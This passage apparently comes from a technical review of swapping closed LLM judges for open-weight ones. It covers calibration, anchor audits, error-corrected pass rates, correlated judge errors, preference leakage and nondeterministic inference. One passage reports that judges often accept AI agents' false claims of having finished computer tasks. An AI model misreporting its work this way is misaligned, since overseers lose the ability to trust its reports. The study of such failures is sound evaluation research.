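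Fitting the line on a more representative sample of 80 randomly chosen proposals typically removed 81% of Qwen's average shift, but only 25% of Gemma's. A straight line cannot make a judge stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones when the old scores do not separate the two groups well.

Individual scores improved very little. Even when Zhang and Yang fitted the line on the whole set, the standard deviation of the differences between versions fell by less than 8%, from 1.14 to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma.

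This result is less bad for Qwen than it looks, because most of the variation was noise that no conversion could remove. When the researchers ran both versions again, the two sets of differences had a correlation of only 0.25. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so the differences were mostly real and calibration failed to capture them.

Calibration can be reasonable when only Qwen's average score on similar proposals is needed, but it does not help with selecting proposals, because a conversion that always rises with the old score leaves their order unchanged.

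### An audit with about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge on an *anchor set*, a fixed set of items that the old and new judges both score, before using that judge for anything important. They set aside 48 proposals for this purpose: 12 sound, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary. The audit checks for the most serious problem first and takes about 200 judge calls, including repeated scoring.

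| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell items apart? | More than half of its scores are identical, or it separates sound from flawed items by less than 0.30 SD | Withhold it |
| Has the order changed? | τ between the judges is lower than τ between two runs of either judge | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Has the level changed? | The judges disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions | Calibrate |

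They settled on these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so they needed to test them on new judges. The first test was the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the anchors, the newer model was 0.45 standard deviations stricter and still separated sound from flawed proposals well. The two models disagreed on 12.5% of accept-or-reject decisions, so the audit recommended calibration.

The researchers then had both models score 220 other proposals. The shift was 0.73 standard deviations and the disagreement was 33%, both much larger than the audit had found on the anchors. Fitting a conversion on the anchors, as the audit had recommended, reduced the disagreement to 19%.

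The other test replaced DeepSeek's v4-flash with its larger v4-pro, which was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient. The audit again recommended calibration, but nobody checked the result on a larger set.

Both tests applied only the thresholds for lost resolution and for accept-or-reject decisions, and left out the audit's question about order. On the published anchor figures, the GPT pair would have failed the order test, because τ was 0.85 between versions but 0.89 and 0.92 between runs of the same version. All three open-weight pairs would have failed it too, including Qwen, which Zhang and Yang describe as mainly a change of level. A test that every pair fails isn't much help in choosing between calibration and rescoring. How far τ falls below the judges' own consistency would be more informative.

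For judges that work normally, about 24 anchors gave the same diagnosis as the full 48 if they included both sound and flawed items. When the researchers drew eight anchors at random, 62% of the draws could not test whether the judge separated sound items from flawed ones. Results close to a threshold need a check with more anchors, and each task needs its own anchors. For example, Qwen's clear shift on research proposals was undetectable on code reviews.

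### Replacing a closed judge with an open one

The study's main comparisons are between successive versions of the same model family. None involves replacing a closed judge with an open-weight one, so applying the results to that case is an inference.

It seems reasonable to extend the results for version changes to changes of model family, because changing families caused at least as much disruption in the study. Zhang and Yang compared all 12 pairs of judges from different open-weight families. The median τ was 0.30, between 40% and 77% of the top 30% changed, and the judges disagreed on up to 59% of accept-or-reject decisions. These comparisons were exploratory, but they give no reason to expect that replacing GPT-4.1 with Qwen would shift only the score level.

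If the order of systems changes when a substitute replaces a closed judge that has shut down, a researcher can only rescore every system with the substitute. If only the score level changes, the researcher can still calibrate on anchors that the closed judge scored before it shut down.

### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

Calibrating the new judge to the old one restores the old score level, including any error in it. If people have labelled some of the answers, a researcher can instead estimate the score people would have given, without using the old judge.

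For pass-or-fail verdicts, one method uses two error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly correct answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of truly incorrect answers that it fails. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and 60 of 100 answers are correct. It passes 54 of the correct answers and 8 of the 40 incorrect ones, so it reports a pass rate of 62%. Working backwards gives the true rate:

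true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

Correcting for each judge's sensitivity and specificity can make scores from different judges comparable. A substitute with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 would pass 52% of the same answers, ten points fewer than the original judge, but the corrected pass rate is 60% for both.

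A fixed adjustment would not correct the scores for every system, because the judge's error varies with the true rate. The original judge in the example reports a true rate of 30% as 41%, 60% as 62%, and 90% as 83%. A real gap of 60 points between two systems can therefore appear as 42.

Researchers have to estimate the error rates from human labels, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

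[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate from n judge verdicts, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ is the specificity. People labelled m₁ answers as correct and m₀ as incorrect. More judge verdicts shrink only the first term, so they cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the human-labelled set, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also points out.

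With 1,000 judge verdicts and 200 human labels, the corrected estimate in the example is 60%, with a margin of about 8 points either way. The uncorrected 62% would have a margin of 3 points, but that margin ignores the judge's errors. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 48 labelled examples per condition were too few for a precise corrected figure.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. It brought the estimated win rates of six chatbots close to the human ones on average, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

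### Adding the average human–judge difference

The other method is simpler and also works for scores on a scale. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 answers an average of 7.4 out of 10. People rate a random sample of 100 further answers from the same system, and their ratings are on average 0.6 points lower than the judge's. The corrected average is 7.4 − 0.6 = 6.8. In general:

corrected average = judge's average + average of (human score − judge's score)

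*Prediction-powered inference* takes the judge's average score on the large set and adds the average difference between the labels and the judge's scores on the labelled sample. A tuned version multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor chosen to minimise the estimate's variance, so an uninformative judge has little influence.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that for pass-or-fail verdicts this method has a smaller variance in large samples than the error-rate correction. Their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues give the following 95% margins for the judge in the example, with 200 randomly sampled human labels:

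| Method | Estimate | Margin with 1,000 judge verdicts | Margin with unlimited judge verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | 60% | ±8.0 points | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±6.0 points | ±5.2 points |
| Tuned version | 60% | ±5.2 points | ±4.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |

With 1,000 verdicts, the error-rate correction is less precise than averaging the 200 human labels alone, and even with unlimited verdicts it is only as precise. Lee and colleagues found similar results with real judges. On one set of Chatbot Arena comparisons, none of the seven judges they tried made the correction more precise than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval.

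The advantage of the error-rate correction is that the labelled answers can come from a set with a different pass rate. Suppose people labelled answers from a stronger system and found 90% correct. The judge would pass 83% of those answers, 7 points too few. Adding 7 points to the weaker system's 62% would give 69%, but its true pass rate is 60%. The error-rate correction would still give 60%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same for both systems.

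That assumption often fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used the open-weight model Mistral Large to judge answers to multiple-choice questions, so true accuracy could be computed from the answer key. The table gives the estimated lead of Gemma 3 12B over Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology | Math |
|---|---|---|
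| True lead | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Judge's verdicts alone | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Error-rate correction, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Error-rate correction, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

Using the same error rates for both models made the comparison worse in both subjects. In biology, it turned a small lead for Gemma into a very large deficit, and the true difference fell well outside the interval. The judge was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by this number, so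 a low value greatly magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

Prediction-powered inference did better, but in biology it still overstated Gemma's lead. No method in the table corrected for a judge that could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Fiedler recommends estimating the error rates separately for each model and making weaker claims when the rates are high or clearly differ between models.

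Fiedler points out that a researcher can reuse the human labels after changing judges, by running the new judge on the labelled answers to estimate its errors. For prediction-powered inference, the labelled answers still have to come from the system being evaluated. Both methods also treat the human labels as correct, so they reproduce any mistakes the raters made.

### How many human labels a judge can save

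If every new system needs its own human labels, the main question is how many of them a judge can replace. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, answer it for pass-or-fail scores. They consider methods that combine judge verdicts with a random sample of human labels and are unbiased, meaning correct on average. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, no such method can make the human labels worth more than this many times their number:

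1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels on one system's answers. With ρ = 0.5, 100 labels are worth at most 133, and with ρ = 0.9, at most 526.

Dorner and colleagues then prove that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with people on at least half of the answers and its agreement rate is no higher than the system's accuracy. The judge can then at most double the effective number of labels. This result covers the typical case of a new system that is better at the task than its judge.

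For example, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 agrees with people on 89% of answers from a system that is correct 90% of the time. Out of 100 answers, it fails 8 of the 10 incorrect ones and 9 of the 90 correct ones. More than half of its "fail" verdicts are wrong, and they are a poor guide to how often the system fails. By the formula, adding this judge's verdicts makes 200 human labels worth at most about 290.

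High agreement with people doesn't ensure that a judge will save human labels or rank systems correctly. If people pass 90% of a system's answers, a judge that passes 90% of them at random would report the right average and agree with people on 82% of the answers. Its correlation with people's judgments would be zero, so it would save no labels. Without human labels to correct its scores, a judge that agrees with people on 90% of every system's answers can guarantee the right order only for systems more than 20 points apart.

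On the multiple-choice test MMLU and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that pass-or-fail verdicts gave more than a twofold gain only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little, but the gain stayed below twofold for the strongest systems.

Their experiments used models from 2024, but newer judges can still often disagree with people. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched 68% of human preferences between chatbot answers. If a chatbot won half of its comparisons and the judge's errors were equally common in both directions, adding the judge's predictions to 100 human votes would estimate the win rate as precisely as at most about 116 human votes alone.

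The factor-of-two limit does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, for example when the judge has a reference answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to a factor of four. An open-weight judge that checks answers against a reliable key could save a lot of human labeling. For open-ended answers from the newest systems, researchers will probably still need at least half the human labels they would need without a judge.

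## Errors that judges share

Researchers who can't afford many human labels sometimes use a second language model to check the first. Agreement between a substitute judge and a strong closed model is good evidence that both are right only if they make their mistakes independently, and language models mostly don't. They learn from much of the same text, some learn from each other's outputs, and many overrate long or polished answers.

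### Two judges that are each right 80% of the time

Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts and each is right on 80% of items. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Two wrong verdicts on a yes-or-no item must match, so the judges agree on 68% of items. If they make all their errors on the same items, they agree on 100%, though each is still right on only 80%.

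Cases in between depend on the correlation between the judges' errors, measured as Pearson's r with each wrong verdict marked 1 and each right verdict marked 0.

| Correlation between errors | Both judges wrong | Agreement | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 76% | 11% |
| 0.50 | 12% | 84% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% |

As agreement rises, each agreed verdict becomes less trustworthy. Kappa doesn't solve this, because it corrects for how often each judge returns yes, not for how often the judge is right. If both judges return yes half the time, kappa rises from 0.36 in the top row to 1 in the bottom row.

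If two substitutes are equally accurate, a researcher who picks the one that agrees more with the original judge will pick the one that repeats more of that judge's mistakes. This improves fidelity to the original judge but not validity.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 open models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

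Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on errors, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and would fool people too. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. In the Hugging Face data, a pair's agreement on errors was about 7 points higher if both models came from the same company, and about 8 points higher if they had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

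Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on hard questions than on easy ones, which suggests that the trend does not arise mainly because the best models' remaining mistakes are on the hardest questions.

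They also tested whether this similarity affects judging. Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how much more its mistakes overlapped with a judge's than their accuracies would predict. Nine open-weight judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer.

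All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, partly because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The study is observational, so it can't prove that the similarity caused the higher scores.

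### Judges that grade their own students

A judge may also favor a system trained on the judge's own outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small open model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the fine-tuned copies against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

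The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If two teachers each gave their own student a win rate of 62% and the other's student 38%, the score would be 24%.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
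| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero score in the bottom row shows only that GPT-4o and Llama gave the students similar win rates, which isn't enough to justify replacing GPT-4o with Llama. If the two judges share the same preferences, each would rate the other's student as highly as its own, and the score would not detect the bias. Given how strongly both disagreed with Gemini, shared preferences seem at least as likely as an absence of bias.

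Much of the effect seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting habits instead lowered it to 9.8%. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, so the bias doesn't depend on recognizing them. The bias was weakest on math and stronger on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing.

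Many systems have trained on GPT-4o's outputs. Because of this leakage, some of them may drop in the rankings when another model replaces GPT-4o as the judge. The drop could correct an unfair advantage, but it would still lower the new judge's correlation with the old leaderboard and make the new judge look like a worse substitute.

### Better judges with the same biases

Yang and colleagues, who found no robust gain between MiniMax releases, also compared four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 as judges. They used LLMBar, PandaLM's test set, votes from Chatbot Arena and 200 technical answers from *Judge's Verdict*. Once they corrected for 18 comparisons between neighboring versions or sizes, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a reliable gain, and only on two of the four datasets, LLMBar (46.3% to 61.7%) and Chatbot Arena. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 scored 76.9%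 and the smallest 77.9%.

No judge was best everywhere, either. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM and mimo-v2-pro on Chatbot Arena.

The study also included bias probes on LLMBar. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax judges', with the newest MiniMax release, M2.7, at the top of that range. Adding harmless padding to an answer produced a measured bias of 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 and about 0.13 for MiniMax. Stronger judges were less biased, but two of them can still agree on a wrong verdict because both preferred the longer answer. Averaging over more items won't remove a preference that favors particular systems.

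### How many votes a panel is worth

Adding judges helps only as far as their errors differ. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as this many independent votes:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Yang and colleagues built juries by running one judge three or five times at temperature 0.7 and taking the majority verdict. On LLMBar, errors correlated across runs at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Five votes are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and about 1.3 at 0.70.

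They illustrate this with the smallest Qwen3, whose accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is an odd example because that judge is wrong more often than right, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. The results on LLMBar are better evidence. The usual formula for independent votes predicted the juries' accuracy there with a median error of 7.8 points, while a formula that included the correlation was off by 0.8.

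Pairs of judges that debated each other changed their verdicts much more. When the smallest Qwen3 debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the opening round and the final verdict. But the program counted any unreadable opening reply as a vote for answer A, so some of the gain may come from later replies being readable. Nobody can check how much, because the program did not save the raw replies.

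Panels of different models do better than repeated runs of one model, but the gain is limited because different models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran five small open-weight models with two prompts each on 1,133 pairs of answers. The errors of these ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was much more accurate, at 91% to 93% per judge, but its errors had a correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would. That correlation makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

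The errors of closed and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, but a stronger open judge would probably be a less independent check than this suggests. The open models in this comparison had at most 9 billion parameters and were right only 66% of the time. Their error rate was so different from the closed judges' that the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.5, even if the open judge had also made every mistake the closed one made. An open model good enough to replace GPT-4.1 would be closer to the closed models in accuracy and would probably share more of their errors.

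Counting every vote as separate evidence can also produce false confidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the ten judges significantly preferred one group of answers. On one part of the benchmark, the difference was significant in 79% of the draws when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when it treated each answer pair as a single observation.

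Unanimous verdicts are also less reliable than they look. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences, each already labeled by 100 people. The models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

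"Wrong" here means different from the majority of the 100 people. Some items have more than one reasonable answer, but this ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task, so people also share errors, but to a lesser extent. That estimate is rough because it treats all annotators as interchangeable.

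### Judges from different families

The common precaution of choosing a second judge from a different company may add little independence. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 models judge 1,019 recordings of AI agents using computers. People had already decided whether the agent in each recording completed its task. Agreement between judges was almost the same within and across model families, and other studies found similarly small gaps.

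| Study | What the judges assessed | Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Computer tasks | Kappa between verdicts | 0.731 | 0.709 |
| Kohli | Pairs of sentences | Correlation between errors | 0.436 | 0.389 |
| Hossain and colleagues, closed models | Pairs of answers | Correlation between errors | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The kappas in the top row measure agreement on all verdicts, so some of that agreement comes from both judges being right. But two judges with the group's average accuracy of 84% and independent errors would have a kappa of only about 0.45. Much of the remaining agreement comes from judges in every family accepting an agent's false claim that it finished a task. Across all the judges, wrongly accepting a failed run was three times as common as wrongly rejecting a successful one. A majority vote of the top three judges scored only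 about a point higher than the best single judge, even though on 99% of the runs at least one judge in the pool was right.

Model family matters more in some settings. In the preference leakage experiments, the score was 23.6% when the teacher was also the judge, 8.9% when the judge was another model from the same series, and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series. Hossain and colleagues found that open-weight judges from the same family made more similar errors than judges from different families on one dataset (a difference of 0.19), but less similar errors on another (−0.08). Family may matter more when a verdict depends on taste than when it depends on whether an agent saved a file. Choosing a judge from another family is a sensible precaution against leakage, but it doesn't make the judge's agreement independent evidence.

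### Agreement depends on whose answers are judged

Two judges can also agree well on one group of systems and badly on another. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied whether chatbots change their political stance to suit the wording of a question. Three open-weight judges rated the stance of each free-text answer on a five-point scale. The table compares the judges' agreement on answers from seven open-weight chatbots and three closed ones. "Same side" means that both judges called the answer for, against or neutral.

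| Judges | r, open chatbots | r, closed chatbots | Same side, open | Same side, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and Command A | 0.75 | 0.56 | 73.0% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Scout | 0.70 | 0.44 | 70.2% | 39.7% |
| Command A and Llama 4 Scout | 0.79 | 0.62 | 78.1% | 57.8% |

The judges disagreed more about the closed chatbots than about the open ones. The share of ratings within one point of each other fell from 85–90% for the open chatbots to 70–79% for the closed ones. The correlation r also fell, though a narrower range of stances in the closed chatbots' answers could by itself lower r. All three judges were among the seven open chatbots, which may have made the open chatbots' answers easier for them to rate consistently.

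On 200 answers, the researchers found a correlation of 0.85 between the median human rating and the median judge rating. All 200 answers came from the open chatbots, the group on which the judges agreed most. The correlation is good evidence that the judges' ratings track human ratings for that group, but it is little evidence that they do so for the other group.

The choice of judge affects some findings more than others. The average shift in stance was in the expected direction for every chatbot and both types of wording change, with every judge. The share of cases in which a change of terminology moved a chatbot to the opposite side varied much more, from 7.8% to 20.5% for the open chatbots and from 0.6% to 11.3% for the closed ones, depending on the judge.

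### Why validation on older systems can expire

A validation set can contain answers only from systems that existed when researchers built it, and the judge may have been better at the task than most of those systems. Kim and colleagues simulated what happens when the judge loses that advantage by using one model's own leaderboard answers as the answer key for all the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly related models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

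Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. An older system gets 70 of those 80 right and the other 30 questions wrong. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the rate found on HELM, so the judge accepts 12 wrong answers and the system scores 82. A newer system gets 90 right, including all 80 that the judge gets right. The judge rejects the other 10 right answers and accepts 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so this system scores 86, only 4 points ahead of the older one when its real lead is 20.

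Validation on older systems would not have revealed this problem. Every system gets the same 12 extra points as long as the judge can also answer all the questions the system gets right, so a system with 40 right answers scores 52 and one with 70 scores 82. The correlation with the true scores is 1 until a system gets questions right that the judge cannot answer.

This is an extreme case. A real judge reads the answer and can sometimes recognize a good one that it could not have written. A reliable reference answer removes most of the problem, but open-ended work often has none, and there the problem is hard to avoid entirely.

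New systems can also make subtler mistakes. Sun and colleagues collected 284 difficult recordings, most of which their human annotators had disagreed on. The best judge's accuracy fell from 89.7% on the full set to 69.7% on these, about what a judge would get by marking every run as a failure. As agents improve, obvious failures should become rarer, and more of the remaining ones may look like successes. The 89.7% would then overstate the judge's accuracy, even if the judge had not changed.

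### What to check besides agreement

Researchers can catch some of these problems by reporting agreement separately for each system, or at least for each group of similar systems, with the newest and strongest systems in their own group. If agreement is clearly worse for the newest systems, researchers shouldn't use the overall figure to defend those systems' scores.

Bias probes are also easy to run. A researcher can swap the order of two answers, pad one of them, or have another model rewrite both in a neutral style, and see which verdicts change. Running the same probes on the original judge while it is still available can show whether the two judges share a bias. If padding shifts both judges' verdicts in the same direction, their agreement about long answers is not evidence that those answers are good.

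Only human labels can reveal an error that both judges make. To save effort, researchers often collect these labels only for items on which the judges disagree. On yes-or-no items, that is enough to tell which judge is more accurate, because two judges that agree are either both right or both wrong. But it leaves the accuracy of each judge unknown, because any errors they share are among the unlabeled items.

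Suppose a substitute and the original agree on 860 of 1,000 items. People label a random 100 of those and find 85 of the agreed verdicts right. They also label 100 of the 140 disputed items and find the substitute right on 50. The substitute's estimated accuracy is

0.86 × 0.85 + 0.14 × 0.50 ≈ 0.80

Labeling only the disputed items and assuming that the agreed verdicts were right would have given an estimate of 93%. Nearly all the uncertainty in the 80% estimate also comes from the agreed items, so extra labels would help most there.

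Human labels can also reduce a known bias. Li and colleagues collected human-labeled comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, then measured how much GPT-4's errors favored that model. Adjusting GPT-4's verdicts with a held-out set cut the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step lowered it only to 15.6, and with a prompt meant to counter the bias, it was 18.3.

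## Repeating an evaluation exactly

Switching to an open-weight judge does nothing about errors that the old and new judges share, but it can make an evaluation repeatable. For a second run to match the first, researchers have to keep all of these the same:

| What to keep fixed | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Weight revision | The developer can upload corrected weights under the same model name |
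| Numerical precision | A copy with 4 bits per parameter rounds more coarsely than one with 16 |
| Chat template | It adds the markers that separate the user's text from the model's reply, so a different template gives the model a different input |
| Prompt | Rewording the instructions can change the verdict |
| Decoding settings | These include the temperature and the maximum length of the reply |
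| Seed | Above temperature 0, it determines the random choice of each word |
| Inference software | Different versions can do the same calculation in a different order |
| Hardware | Different processors can round the same calculation differently |
| Parser | Two parsers can extract different verdicts from one reply |

With a closed judge, a researcher controls only the prompt, the parser and some of the decoding settings. With an open-weight judge, the researcher can control everything in the table, and most of it fits in a short text file. The weights are much bigger, about 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each. A copy is still worth keeping, because the developer can delete a revision from the site that hosts it.

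### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same reply

The same prompt often produces different replies even at temperature 0, a setting that should prevent this by making the model always pick the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). This happens even when researchers run the model on their own machines with popular programs such as vLLM and SGLang. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from September 2025, traces the main cause to changes in the number of requests that a server processes together.

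Computers round the results of additions, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 again leaves 1000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1008 to 1010. Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing can happen.

A language model calculates the probability of each token through many such sums. To save time, a server groups incoming requests into a batch. If the batch is large, each processor core can add up a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then add their partial results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it,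 which a researcher can neither see nor control.

Usually the most probable token is far enough ahead that these tiny differences don't matter. But when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model picks. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the reply can change too. A judge that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict may therefore reach a different verdict.

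Thinking Machines Lab found that multiplying one row of numbers alone gave a different result from multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time. The lab argues that a more common explanation for varying results, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order and the computer adds their results as they arrive, is mostly wrong for language models.

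The remedy is *batch-invariant* software, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports running one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0. The standard version of vLLM produced 80 different replies, and the batch-invariant version produced one. The batch-invariant version is slower because it can no longer choose the fastest way to divide up each sum. It took 42 seconds on a task that took the standard version 26. At that rate, a one-hour evaluation would take a little over an hour and a half, which seems acceptable for results that others will want to check. The lab also released code that can run the open model Qwen3-8B this way, as the software developer Willison (2025) notes.

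A researcher with sole use of a machine could also send the judge one request at a time, which keeps the batch size constant but is usually much slower. Neither method guarantees the same replies on a different processor or software version.

### Open models on hosted services

A researcher who calls an open-weight model through a hosted service gives up much of this control. The host chooses the precision, chat template, software and hardware, and can change them without notice. Other customers' requests also affect the batch size. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, warn that hosted models can drift when providers update them, and treat their results as a snapshot of their five weeks of testing. But if the host withdraws the model, the researcher can run the same weights on another host or a local machine, an option that users of a closed model don't have.

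The service may not even report its settings. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reached its hosted judges through an intermediary that set the temperature and seed without disclosing them. To see how much this mattered, the researchers repeated 72 requests. The judges' replies changed in 30 cases, but only one change affected whether the judge caught an error. When the researchers resent a larger set of prompts, no more than 12 of any judge's 1,152 scores changed. Because replies can differ in wording but give the same verdict, researchers who report how often results change should specify whether they compared wording or verdicts.

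One simple safeguard is to save the model identifiers from both the request and the response, as *Beyond Leaderboards* does. A mismatch can reveal that the service silently used a different model, although matching identifiers don't rule out changes to the software behind them.

### How often verdicts change

In *Beyond Leaderboards*, 16.2% of verdicts changed at temperature 0, a higher rate than in most other results. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), which seems to describe the same test, specifies that the figure compares two calls with identical input. The judge had to decide whether the behavior of database code was deliberate or accidental, which may simply be a hard question. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that frontier judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when researchers repeated prompts at temperature 0 or added a random string to them.

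Ayyagari (2026) reports the most detailed measurements in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, running four closed judges ten times each at temperature 0 on saved answers from ten systems. For each item, Ayyagari compared every pair of runs and counted how often the verdicts differed. On Arena-Hard, they differed in an average of 0.13% of pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true rates may be higher, because the platform could have answered some requests with stored replies instead of running the judge again.

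These changes did not always affect the leaderboard. With Gemini as the judge, the top one, top three and top five systems were the same in all ten runs. With the two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

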